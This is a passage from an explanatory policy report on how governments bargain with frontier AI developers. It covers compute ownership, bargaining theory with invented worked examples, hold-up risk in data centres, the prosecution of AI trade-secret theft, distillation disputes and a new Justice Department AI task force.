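# The bargaining power of states over private frontier AI developers

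## What developers own and what they still need from states

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI (now SpaceXAI) are the best known, and all four are American or American-owned. They have more money for AI than most governments, and more compute, which is the computing power used to train and run the models. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

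Developers also depend on governments, however much money they have. A developer needs courts that will enforce its contracts, protection from spies and saboteurs, land and electricity for data centres, and permission to sell what it makes. These are state functions, meaning things a government does or permits that the developer needs. This dependence gives states bargaining power, the ability to move the terms of a deal in their favour. It also gives developers a reason to look for private substitutes, which are services they can buy or build to perform part of a state function.

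### The companies and their suppliers

Some frontier AI developers own little of the computing power they use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these five companies for computing power. Google DeepMind presumably uses Google's chips, which Google also allocates to its other products and cloud customers.

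The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, shows that it now relies on many suppliers for compute. It has contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* puts their total at roughly $637 billion, a sum the outlet calculated itself. Several of the suppliers are also investors in Anthropic, and Google is a competitor as well. According to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon took part in a $26 billion private share sale alongside the public one.

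A government can put pressure on a developer that owns few chips by regulating chips or cloud services, even if the rules don't mention the developer. But chip and cloud suppliers have their own interests and lobbyists, which the government then has to deal with as well.

### The several kinds of state

The state also consists of many bodies, and in the United States none of them can make commitments on behalf of the others. The national executive buys AI for the armed forces, runs the intelligence services and issues export licences. Congress passes laws and approves spending, and judges can suspend the actions of either. The individual states regulate much of the electricity business, while county and city councils decide what a landowner may build.

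The White House can promise developers electricity, but delivering it depends partly on others. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins 2025), written by two former Biden White House officials, describes how President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres, while his main budget law and other executive actions cut back support for new energy, including transmission projects. State and local rules add further delay, especially for power lines that cross state borders. The executive can also reverse its own decisions. In July 2025, after heavy lobbying by industry, the administration dropped its April decision to cut China off from newer AI chips.

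Some foreign governments also have leverage, because their countries produce supplies that no American developer can replace at home. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* lists the main ones: Taiwan for chip manufacture, South Korea for high-bandwidth memory, the Netherlands for lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips) and Japan for specialty chemicals. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion argued that European leaders should give up on building every layer of AI themselves and use such choke points to bargain for a supply of models. This is sensible advice for the Netherlands, but it offers much less to a country with no choke point, which has only its market to bargain with.

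### How large the gap is

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides the best long-run evidence on who owns AI supercomputers. It uses public information on about 500 systems that came into operation between 2019 and early 2025. Each system had AI chips and, when it started up, at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. The paper classifies owners as private companies, public bodies (governments and universities) or mixed, a category that includes private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. Companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%.

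The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of existing capacity, so adding one large system could change these percentages. It probably overstates the public share, because governments publish more about their computers than companies do, and the true figure may well be lower than 15%. The data end in March 2025. Epoch AI reports that total computing power had been growing 1.8-fold a year for public systems and 2.7-fold for private ones. If those rates have held, the gap has widened since.

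El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was the largest known public system, and Pilz and colleagues put its performance at 22% of that of xAI's Colossus. El Capitan cost about $600 million and Colossus an estimated $7 billion. Even when the public share of ownership is small, a government agency can get compute by renting private machines through a cloud service, but it does so as a customer. Pilz and colleagues also point out that when companies run most of the leading systems and say little about them, officials struggle to find out how much capacity their own country has.

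Spending has climbed steeply since then. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft's planned 2026 capital spending (money for long-lived things such as buildings and chips) at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. By his count, the four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter. The Financial Times counted $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The two counts differ mainly in their figures for Amazon.

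Among the developers proper, Anthropic has the most visible accounts. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and Israel National News gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. In June 2026 the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than two hundred times the price of the El Capitan supercomputer. In November it raised over $107 billion more at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports. OpenAI remains private, and its figures are less certain. An unnamed source told Reuters in October that OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* repeats that figure.

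### Why the figures mislead

Companies have overtaken governments in spending on AI, but not in overall spending. The United States federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, nearly ten times what the four firms plan to invest in 2026.

Heavy spending has also left the four firms with less spare cash. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion, and Google had by then committed itself to $924 billion of future purchases. A company that has spent its cash on buildings and signed contracts for the chips to fill them cannot easily wait out a long permit dispute. Its heavy investment may therefore be a reason to settle quickly, even though it looks like a sign of strength.

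Market value and reported losses also need careful reading. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, Fortune), but $72.4 billion of it was a non-cash charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. The operating loss was only $693 million. The valuation is a guess about future sales. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers of the shares thought up to $2 trillion was fair in early October, and some were considering $1.1 trillion a month later. Anyone making such a guess assumes that governments will keep allowing the sales.

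The most useful public assets are the powers to tax, fine, prosecute and forbid, which have no price. Budgets pay for the officials who use these powers but have no entry for the powers themselves. The power to fine shows up in a company's accounts only after someone has used it. The European Commission needed no AI chips to collect a fine from Google, which listed the payment among the factors that reduced its cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

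### Four functions and their substitutes

A developer needs four kinds of things from states, and private arrangements partly meet each need.

| State function | What the developer gets | Nearest private substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Law and courts | Enforceable contracts, a corporate form, prosecution of thieves | Arbitration: binding settlement by private judges whom both sides have agreed to use |
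| Protection | Defence against armed attack, sabotage and espionage | Guards and security staff, with insurance against the losses |
| Sites and power | Land, building permits, a connection to the grid | On-site generation: power plants at the data centre itself |
| Permission to sell and export | Public contracts, customers at home, markets abroad | Moving operations or sales to another country |

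These substitutes vary considerably in quality. A developer with enough money can buy a power plant to supply electricity beside its data centre, though it will still need a permit to build it. Arbitration can settle a dispute between two willing companies, but if the loser refuses to pay, the winner needs a court to seize the assets. Permission to sell has no private substitute. A developer that loses it in one country can only seek it from another government, and then depends on that government instead.

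Companies' dependence on law is easy to overlook because they rarely have to ask for its protection. According to Kahawatungu, for instance, Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, while a separate trust elects most of the board. That division of control exists because courts will uphold it.

### The exchange that Buchanan and Collins propose

If states and developers each hold something the other lacks, they might trade. Buchanan and Collins made that case in Foreign Affairs at the end of 2025. They argue that American AI advanced a long way on private capital without much government help, but that further progress depends on resources only a government can provide or facilitate.

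Buchanan and Collins put energy first among the things developers need from the government. They cite an estimate by Anthropic that the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. They want companies to pay for the construction and the government to remove delays in permits and grid connections. Developers also need people from abroad. In a Georgetown University study covering 2010 to 2021, 70% of the top AI researchers based in the United States were born in other countries, so visas matter to developers about as directly as chips do. The last need is help against espionage: intelligence about foreign hacking attempts, support in vetting foreign recruits and advice on security. Buchanan and Collins most fear the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying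 to train it.

In return, developers would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use frontier models, and lend them engineers for this purpose. They would explain their work to officials who, in the authors' view, understand too little of it. They would also deepen their safety testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. When the article appeared, this testing was voluntary, and some companies had agreed to let the center examine new systems before release.

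Both authors had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and Buchanan discloses that he advises AI companies, including Anthropic. These ties may help explain the proposal's optimistic view of what the two sides want from each other, though they don't make it wrong. Their main historical model is nineteenth-century American railways, which private firms planned and built while the government supplied the laws, permits and safety rules. They concede that grand bargains "often work better as tag lines than as policy" and expect constant renegotiation.

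A harder problem is that Buchanan and Collins describe an exchange of favours but say little about what happens when one side refuses. If a developer would not let the military use its model in a particular way, the government could hold back permits or warnings about foreign hackers, but both are poor threats. Holding back warnings would be self-defeating, because a successful theft would hurt the United States as well as the company. Slowing permits might push the next data centre to the Persian Gulf, which Buchanan and Collins themselves regard as dangerous because a foreign host could cut off the supply of computing power. Withholding permission to sell is a much better threat, and although such permission plays almost no part in their bargain, it was at the centre of the dispute between Anthropic and the United States government in 2026.

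During that dispute, Roytburg (2026) described the problem in a Fortune article, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*: "The government can shut it down." Five months later, investors gave the company more than $100 billion. They may have thought the threat was empty, or that it was real but too damaging for the government to carry out. The second reading suggests why a state with less money and less compute can dictate terms in one negotiation and fail in the next. A government is strong when it can withhold something the developer needs and cannot get elsewhere, with little harm to the public. It is weak when a substitute is good enough, when another government will step in, or when its own agencies have come to rely on the models. The developer's wealth matters mainly because it determines which substitutes the developer can buy and how long it can wait.

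## How to work out what a state function is worth in a negotiation

What a government can get in return for a permit depends on how much each side would lose without a deal. The mathematician John Nash turned this idea into a formula in 1950, and economists have since worked out when it applies and when its results are misleading. The formula needs only two numbers, and although both are hard to estimate in a real dispute, even rough guesses show which facts matter most.

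### The equal split

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who could both gain by cooperating and had more than one possible deal. He measured each party's gain from the disagreement outcome, which is what that party has while there is no deal. He then set conditions for a reasonable agreement. The parties should never settle on a deal if another would make both of them better off. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. If they would pick a deal from a list, they should still pick it after other deals are removed. Their choice should not depend on the units each party uses to measure its gains. Nash proved that the only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible.

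To apply this to a firm and a state, let F be what the firm loses if there is no deal, S what the state loses, and T the payment from the firm to the state. A deal then leaves the firm better off by F − T and the state better off by S + T. Nash's rule picks the T that maximises

(F − T) × (S + T).

The two gains add up to F + S whatever T is, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. So F − T = S + T, which gives

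T = (F − S) / 2.

The payment rises by fifty cents for each extra dollar the firm would lose and falls by fifty cents for each extra dollar the state would lose. A threat that would cost both sides the same amount therefore does not increase the payment.

Governments rarely sell permits for cash, so T stands for the value of whatever the firm concedes: taxes, a new substation, cheap access to its models, or safety tests it would rather avoid. Nash's rule also works for barter, and his own example was a trade of items such as a book, a pen and a knife. When the firm offers something other than cash, both sides do best with concessions that burden the firm little and help the state a lot. Lending engineers to the armed forces, as Buchanan and Collins propose, might be one such concession.

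Nash assumed that both parties were rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. In the simple case he studied, neither could affect the other's welfare without consent. A state, however, can fine a company or ban its products without the company's consent. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a later model of Nash's that allows for this. Each side first makes a binding threat about what it will do if talks fail, and the two threats together determine the disagreement outcome. When money can change hands, the state's best threat is the one that makes the firm's loss exceed the state's by the most. This result depends on both sides being committed to carrying out their threats.

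### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a data centre that will earn $10 billion a year once it has power. If the state refuses to connect it to the grid, the site opens three years late, so F is $30 billion. The state would lose $4 billion in fees and taxes, which is S. Ignoring interest, T is (30 − 4) / 2 = $13 billion, and a deal leaves each side $17 billion better off than no deal. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for its own grid connection, so a three-year delay is plausible.

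Suppose now that the developer could install gas turbines at the site. They would be ready after one year and would cost an extra $1 billion a year for the remaining two. Without a deal, the developer would lose $10 billion in the first year and $2 billion after that, so F falls to 12 and T to 4. The turbines save the developer $9 billion even if it never buys them, because the state knows that it could. (This keeps S at 4. If a turbine-powered site would still pay half of those fees and taxes, S would be 2 and T would be 5.)

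The developer would be better off still if a rival state could connect an equivalent site only three months later. It would then lose a quarter of a year's earnings, so F is 2.5 and T is −0.75. Because T is negative, the first state pays the developer $750 million to stay.

The turbines may also need a permit from the first state. If there is no rival and the state refuses that permit as well, F goes back to 30 and T to 13, so the substitute is worth nothing in the negotiation, however good the engineering is. Refusing both permits works only if one authority controls them or two authorities act together. A city that wants the site might approve the turbines while the state government is still holding out.

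### Patience and credibility

Nash's formula leaves out the haggling. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein published a model that puts it in, which Binmore and his co-authors set out in their survey. The two sides take turns to propose a division of the total gain, and each refusal costs them a round of delay. Let δF be the fraction of its value that a gain keeps for the firm after one round of waiting, and δS the same for the state. Call the firm's share x when the firm makes the offer, and the state's share y when the state does. The firm has to leave the state just as much as the state could get by refusing and making its own offer a round later, so x = 1 − δS·y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δF·x. Together these give

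x = (1 − δS) / (1 − δF·δS).

If both fractions are 0.9, whoever proposes first gets about 53%. As the rounds get shorter, that advantage disappears, and the firm's share approaches rS / (rF + rS), where rF and rS are the rates at which the firm and the state discount the future. If the two rates are equal, the split is equal. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that bargaining also leads to Nash's solution when the parties fear a breakdown of the talks rather than delay.

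The more impatient a side is, the smaller its share of the gain. In the invented example, the total gain is $34 billion. If the developer discounts the future at twice the state's rate, it gets a third of that, and T rises from $13 billion to about $18.7 billion. It is hard to say in general which side is more impatient. A developer loses ground to competitors every month that a data centre stands idle, but a governor facing an autumn election may be in even more of a hurry.

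The formula also assumes that the state would carry out its threat to refuse the connection for three years, even though doing so would cost it $4 billion. In Rubinstein's model, a threat has no effect unless the party making it would be better off carrying it out when the time came. Suppose the developer expects the state to give in after one year. F is then 10 and S falls in proportion to about 1.3, so T is about $4.3 billion. In this example, doubts about the state's resolve help the developer almost as much as the turbines do.

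### When an alternative only caps the price

So far the example has treated every alternative as something the developer has while talks continue. A different rule applies to moving to another state, which ends the talks. Economists call this an outside option, meaning the best alternative a party can take if it leaves the negotiation for good. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explain that an outside option matters only if it is worth more than the party would get by bargaining, because a threat to leave for something worse isn't believable. If it is worth more, the other side has to match it but need not offer more.

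If the developer has no alternative, bargaining leaves it $17 billion better off than a three-year delay would. The turbines would leave it 30 − 12 = $18 billion better off. Because this is more than $17 billion, the state has to let the developer keep $18 billion, so T falls from 13 to 12, whereas under the equal split it fell to 4. If the turbines cost an extra $2.5 billion a year, they would leave the developer only $15 billion better off, and T would stay at 13.

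| Developer's alternative | F ($bn) | T if it sets the disagreement outcome ($bn) | T if it only caps the price ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13 | 13 |
| Turbines at $1bn a year extra | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Turbines at $2.5bn a year extra | 15 | 5.5 | 13 |
| Rival state, three months later | 2.5 | −0.75 | 2.5 |
| Turbines that the state refuses to permit | 30 | 13 | 13 |

The cap has some experimental support. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, report that it predicted people's behaviour well in comparison with the conventional method, which treats the outside option as the disagreement outcome. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, argues that most legal bargaining involves outside options and that scholars who assumed an equal split got wrong results. Who may leave, and when, also matters. In theory,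 a party gains a great deal if it can walk out as soon as the other side rejects its offer. An experiment by Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, confirmed this after allowing for many participants' dislike of unequal outcomes. A state agency has this kind of power if it can set a deadline and then close the file, and nobody can make it reopen the file.

The equal split applies when the developer can use its alternative and keep negotiating, and the cap applies when using the alternative would end the talks. In a wage dispute, the relevant disagreement outcome is what each side lives on during the strike. Rented turbines play the same role while the grid application is pending, because once they are on, waiting costs the developer only $1 billion a year. The cap fits a developer that signs a twenty-year gas contract and gives up on the grid, or one that builds elsewhere. The equal split also applies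 if an outside event, such as an election or a court ruling, might end the talks against both sides' wishes, because each side's fallback then affects the deal even if neither would choose to use it.

Under the cap, a rival state brings the price down to $2.5 billion but doesn't make the first state pay the developer. Yet governments do pay developers to come, often in tax breaks, and bidding between governments can explain why. If the rival also values the site at $4 billion, it will offer up to that amount to win it. By moving, the developer would lose $2.5 billion from the delay and gain $4 billion from the rival, so the first state has to pay it $1.5 billion to stay.

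### Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain

The example describes a single negotiation, but a data centre operates for many years. After the developer has built it and cannot recover the investment elsewhere, a state can demand better terms, which economists call hold-up.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press. A publisher agrees to pay the press's owner $5,500 a day to use it, which just covers the $1,500 cost of running the press and the $4,000 cost of paying it off. Once the press is installed, moving it elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day. A second publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500. The first publisher can therefore cut its payment to just above $3,500, and the owner will still do better by accepting. That puts $2,000 a day at risk. Without the second publisher,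 the amount at risk would be $3,000, which is the $4,000 the press earns after running costs minus the $1,000 it would earn elsewhere.

The press owner can also demand better terms from the publisher by threatening to remove the press. A newspaper that misses an edition loses money at once, so the threat is believable even if removing the press would break the contract and a court would forbid it. A developer has similar power over an agency that has built its work around the developer's models.

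Fear of hold-up is costly even if nobody tries it. Klein and colleagues point out that the parties invest less and pay for standby equipment they wouldn't otherwise want. For example, a developer might buy turbines even where grid power is cheaper. The usual remedies are to merge or to sign a long contract. A developer cannot merge with a state, and if it signs a contract with one, that state also runs the courts that would enforce it. A later section covers treaties and arbitration outside the host country, which address this problem. Reputation also helps, because a state that squeezes one investor may deter the next.

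Klein and colleagues mention "opportunistic" countries only in a footnote. Raymond Vernon had already focused on the behaviour of host countries in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). His thesis, known as the obsolescing bargain, is that a host state's power grows once a foreign investor's capital is sunk. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that the first deal favours the company, but over time its assets become hostages and the government can impose more conditions. According to Eden (2000), Vernon had natural resources in mind.

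Mining and oil companies knew this pattern well. *Patterns and Trends in Agreements with Foreign Countries* describes concessions that looked reasonable to both sides when they signed them, but that many people in the host country saw as a giveaway five or ten years later. By then, they had forgotten how anxious the government had been to attract capital, and that the company might have found nothing. By the 1970s, widespread nationalisation in developing countries had made large foreign-owned mines and oilfields a marginal part of international investment. That supports Vernon's thesis, but this was also a period of decolonisation and rising commodity prices, so sunk capital may not explain all of the nationalisation.

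Later work narrowed the thesis. Fagre and Wells (1982), in *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments*, found that the foreign-owned share of a subsidiary appeared to depend on the company's level of technology, product range, exports to other parts of the group and competitors. A company that keeps supplying something the host cannot get elsewhere should therefore keep much of its power after it has built its facilities. Eden and colleagues proposed replacing Vernon's model with one of political bargaining. *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* goes further and argues that investment agreements now protect investors from renegotiation, so governments must get the first contract right.

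### What is sunk in a data centre

Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a briefing for investors, applies the same reasoning to AI. States compete for data centres by offering tax breaks, quick permits and access to the grid. Once the developer has paid for land, buildings, cooling and substations, it cannot move them, so the state gains leverage. Investors often assume that taxes and power terms will stay stable for ten to twenty years, but later governments could change them in that time. Quinn Emanuel is a law firm that brings claims against states, so it has a reason to stress this risk, but its point about immobile buildings is sound.

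Workers can, however, unplug the chips inside and ship them to another site. The chips also lose value quickly as better ones come out. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a site earns $10 billion a year after running costs, and that its chips would earn $6 billion a year elsewhere after the cost of moving them. The state can then impose a levy of up to $4 billion a year before the developer does better by removing the chips. If the chips were as immobile as an oil well, the state could take almost the whole $10 billion. But moving the chips is a real alternative only if another site has spare electricity, and taking them abroad may require an export licence.

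Because chips age quickly, delay helps the state in a short dispute and the developer in a long one. A chip that sits idle for a year loses a good part of its useful life, so the developer is impatient to settle. But after several years the developer has to buy a new generation of chips, and it can put them anywhere. If the state pressed it hard over the last generation, it may leave the building empty. A mine owner has no such regular chance to leave, so the obsolescing bargain fits the buildings and substations much better than the chips.

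### Concessions that nobody asks for

A company's power isn't always visible in a negotiation. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments in market economies depend on private investment for jobs and tax revenue. If a policy makes investment less attractive, companies invest less, without needing to organise or even complain. Officials expect this and avoid such policies, so business gets much of what it wants without asking. Political scientists call this the structural power of business, to distinguish it from lobbying and campaign donations.

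In the worked example, an official who can do the arithmetic might offer the subsidy before the developer requests one, and outsiders would see no threat or dispute. Anyone who judged the balance of power by counting public conflicts would therefore underestimate the developers' power, because most conflicts that reach the newspapers are ones in which one side misjudged the other.

Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke (2014) examined when companies' structural power fails by comparing the 2008 bank rescues in Britain and the United States. The large American banks could not defy their regulators, because their future income depended on the American market. HSBC earned most of its revenue outside Britain, so it could refuse to join the British government's plan. They concluded that structural power depends on where companies make their money, and that companies can also use it deliberately.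 An AI developer with mostly American customers would be more like the American banks, however much it spends on data centres.

Structural power also weakens when voters don't want the investment. Quinn Emanuel notes growing public resistance to data centres and the pressure they put on electricity and water. If the state in the example would be $4 billion better off without the site, S is −4 and T rises to $17 billion. The developer then has to compensate the state for accepting the site as well as share the gains.

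### A test for each state function

Few real disputes come with reliable values for F and S. Four questions about each state function give a rough idea of them.

1. **How much would the developer lose without it?** The price of the thing withheld is a poor guide. Akimitsu shows that when an input makes up a small share of a product's cost, even a large price rise barely changes that cost, but losing the input stops production. If electricity is a tenth of a data centre's costs, a 20% price rise adds 2%, while a refused connection may leave the whole site idle.

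2. **What would a private substitute cost, and how long would it take?** Delay can matter more than expense, as it did with the turbines, where the one-year wait accounted for $10 billion of the $12 billion loss. A substitute that the developer can use while it keeps negotiating is worth more than one it can only use by leaving.

3. **Does the substitute itself need a state?** If it needs the same state's permission, it may be worth nothing. If it needs another state's, the developer gains most when several states are competing for it.

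4. **Is the threat to withhold both lawful and believable?** A government may have a clear legal right to refuse something and still be unlikely to do so, because the refusal would hurt its own agencies or voters. An unlawful refusal can still work for a while, if the developer loses more by waiting for a court than by giving in.

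## Courts, company law and the prosecution of theft

If every court closed, a developer with enough guards could keep its chips for a while, but it would lose most of its other assets. A contract for cloud computing has value because a judge will award damages if the supplier breaks it. A share consists of votes and claims on profit that exist only in company law. Even chips and land are worth more with legal title, because a lender will accept them as security only if a court would let it seize them.

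Someone who copies a developer's model weights deprives it only of exclusive use of the model. Trade-secret law is meant to restore that exclusivity. In the United States it covers information that has economic value because competitors don't know it, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights and training methods fit this definition well. But the protection ends when the information becomes public, so a leak can destroy the trade secret even if the leaker goes to prison.

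### What happens after a theft

A developer that discovers a theft can sue without waiting for the government. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal judge can order the thief to stop using the secret, award damages and, in extreme cases, have the copied files seized before the thief learns of the lawsuit. A lawsuit works best when both sides have assets in the country and want to keep doing business there. OpenAI and Apple, neither of which can ignore a federal judge's orders for these reasons, are accusing each other before the same judge in California. OpenAI alleges that a former employee took files about an unreleased product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*, and Apple had already made nearly identical allegations.

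A Chinese company with no American assets or customers can ignore American judgments, because Chinese courts rarely enforce them. Most Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download them. If a stolen method ends up in such a model, a court order against the company that released it won't recover the copies already downloaded.

The developer can also go to the FBI. Prosecutors can get search warrants and put people in prison, which no private security firm can do. They can bring two main charges. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen, but prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would.

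That proof was missing in the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the indictment alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. During that time he was also discussing a job as chief technology officer with a Chinese start-up. In 2023 he founded his own company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

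A jury convicted Ding of seven counts of espionage and seven of trade secret theft in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when copying the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a Chinese state-backed talent programme only later in 2023. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

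The sentence was short partly because federal guidelines tie the punishment to the victim's financial loss. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered none, and they had told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The standard range was zero to six months, and Chhabria went above it because he thought it understated the seriousness of the theft. Earlier sentences in the same district were similar in length. A former Broadcom engineer who consulted stolen secrets while working for a China-based start-up got eight months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Anthony Levandowski, who took Google's self-driving-car secrets, got eighteen months, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

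More than four years passed between Ding's first upload and his sentence, a long time in an industry that releases new chips every year or two. A year in prison may well deter an engineer with a good salary, but it is unlikely to deter a company or government that expects to gain billions from the theft.

Ding was also easy to arrest because he was a permanent resident of the United States and still lived there. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and Chinese law forbids the extradition of Chinese citizens, so an American indictment of someone in China mainly restricts where that person can safely travel. In 2018, for example, Belgium extradited Xu Yanjun to the United States. Xu was a Chinese intelligence officer who had travelled to Belgium to obtain an American company's aircraft-engine secrets, and an American judge later sentenced him to twenty years in prison.

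### Models trained on a rival's outputs

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without stealing any files, by training its own model on the better model's answers. This method is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of distilling its model Claude. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic alleged they had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not offer in China. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest campaign yet. OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek in February and, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026), about Moonshot in September.

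These allegations come from competitors that want tighter rules on China. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic's complaints were meant to hold China back. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The disagreement is over whether a company may distill a competitor's model without permission.

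American law helps a developer less when others exploit its model's answers than when they steal its files. Customers can read the answers, so they are not secret. Trade-secret law also allows reverse engineering. It forbids obtaining a secret by misrepresentation, so the fake accounts matter, but the developer would still have to prove that the answers revealed a secret. Copyright law doesn't protect text that has no human author. The remaining basis for a claim is the terms of service, which Anthropic accused the three companies of violating, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. A claim for breach of contract is worth little if the defendant has no assets within the court's reach.

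OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have therefore begun using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about attempts to copy their models, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports. This private substitute for enforcement depends on the government's tolerance, because competition law limits what rivals may do together. Sharing information can help the developers find and close suspicious accounts, but it cannot recover what those accounts have already collected.

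Developers have also appealed to the executive and Congress. Anthropic argued that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips, so the copying was a reason to keep export controls. OpenAI sent its February complaint to a congressional committee. The White House has promised to share intelligence on model copying with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Developers have a right to sue, but courts offer so little protection against foreign copying that they also need intelligence and favourable export rules, which officials are free to refuse. Unnamed officials put the lost profit at billions of dollars a year. That figure reached the press through a single anonymous source, but if it is even roughly right, the government's help is valuable.

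Granting them may also provoke retaliation. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

### The Super Intelligence Task Force

The Justice Department has since put its AI cases under one group. Attorney General Todd Blanche created the Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October 2026, and the department announced it on 5 November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The National Law Review lists six tasks:

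- organising the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI
- sorting out overlaps between investigations
- recommending which offences prosecutors should concentrate on
- dealing with other agencies, above all the Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs
- taking over an earlier AI task force and coordinating the civil suits that the department brings
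- writing guidance on prosecutions and corporate compliance, and advising on laws that would promote AI "without burdensome regulation"

A developer that has lost secrets benefits from having representatives of the FBI, the National Security Division and the criminal prosecutors in one place. This should help when a theft involves several cities or agencies. It would not have saved the espionage charges against Ding, which failed for lack of evidence, and it cannot bring a suspect back from China.

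The task force can also investigate developers. The memorandum lists "individual or corporate actors engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct" among its targets. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, the Antitrust Division and the National Fraud Enforcement Division will send members. The article also reports that Stephen Weiss, one of the task force's leaders, said the department would press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave. A developer could face questions about what it told investors or government customers, its agreements with competitors, or weak controls on its models.

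A developer that reports a theft will therefore be asking for help from a body that could also investigate it. That gives the developer a reason to stay on good terms with the department, even if no official mentions the connection. The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they open an AI case and before they bring charges or settle. The National Law Review points out that this gives companies' lawyers another set of officials to approach. It also gives senior appointees an early chance to encourage or discourage a case. The task force is too new for anyone to know whether they will do so.

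An AI developer's good relations with the Justice Department could hurt it in Congress. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the newly elected Democratic majorities will investigate what technology companies have done over the past two years.

### What OpenAI conceded to restructure

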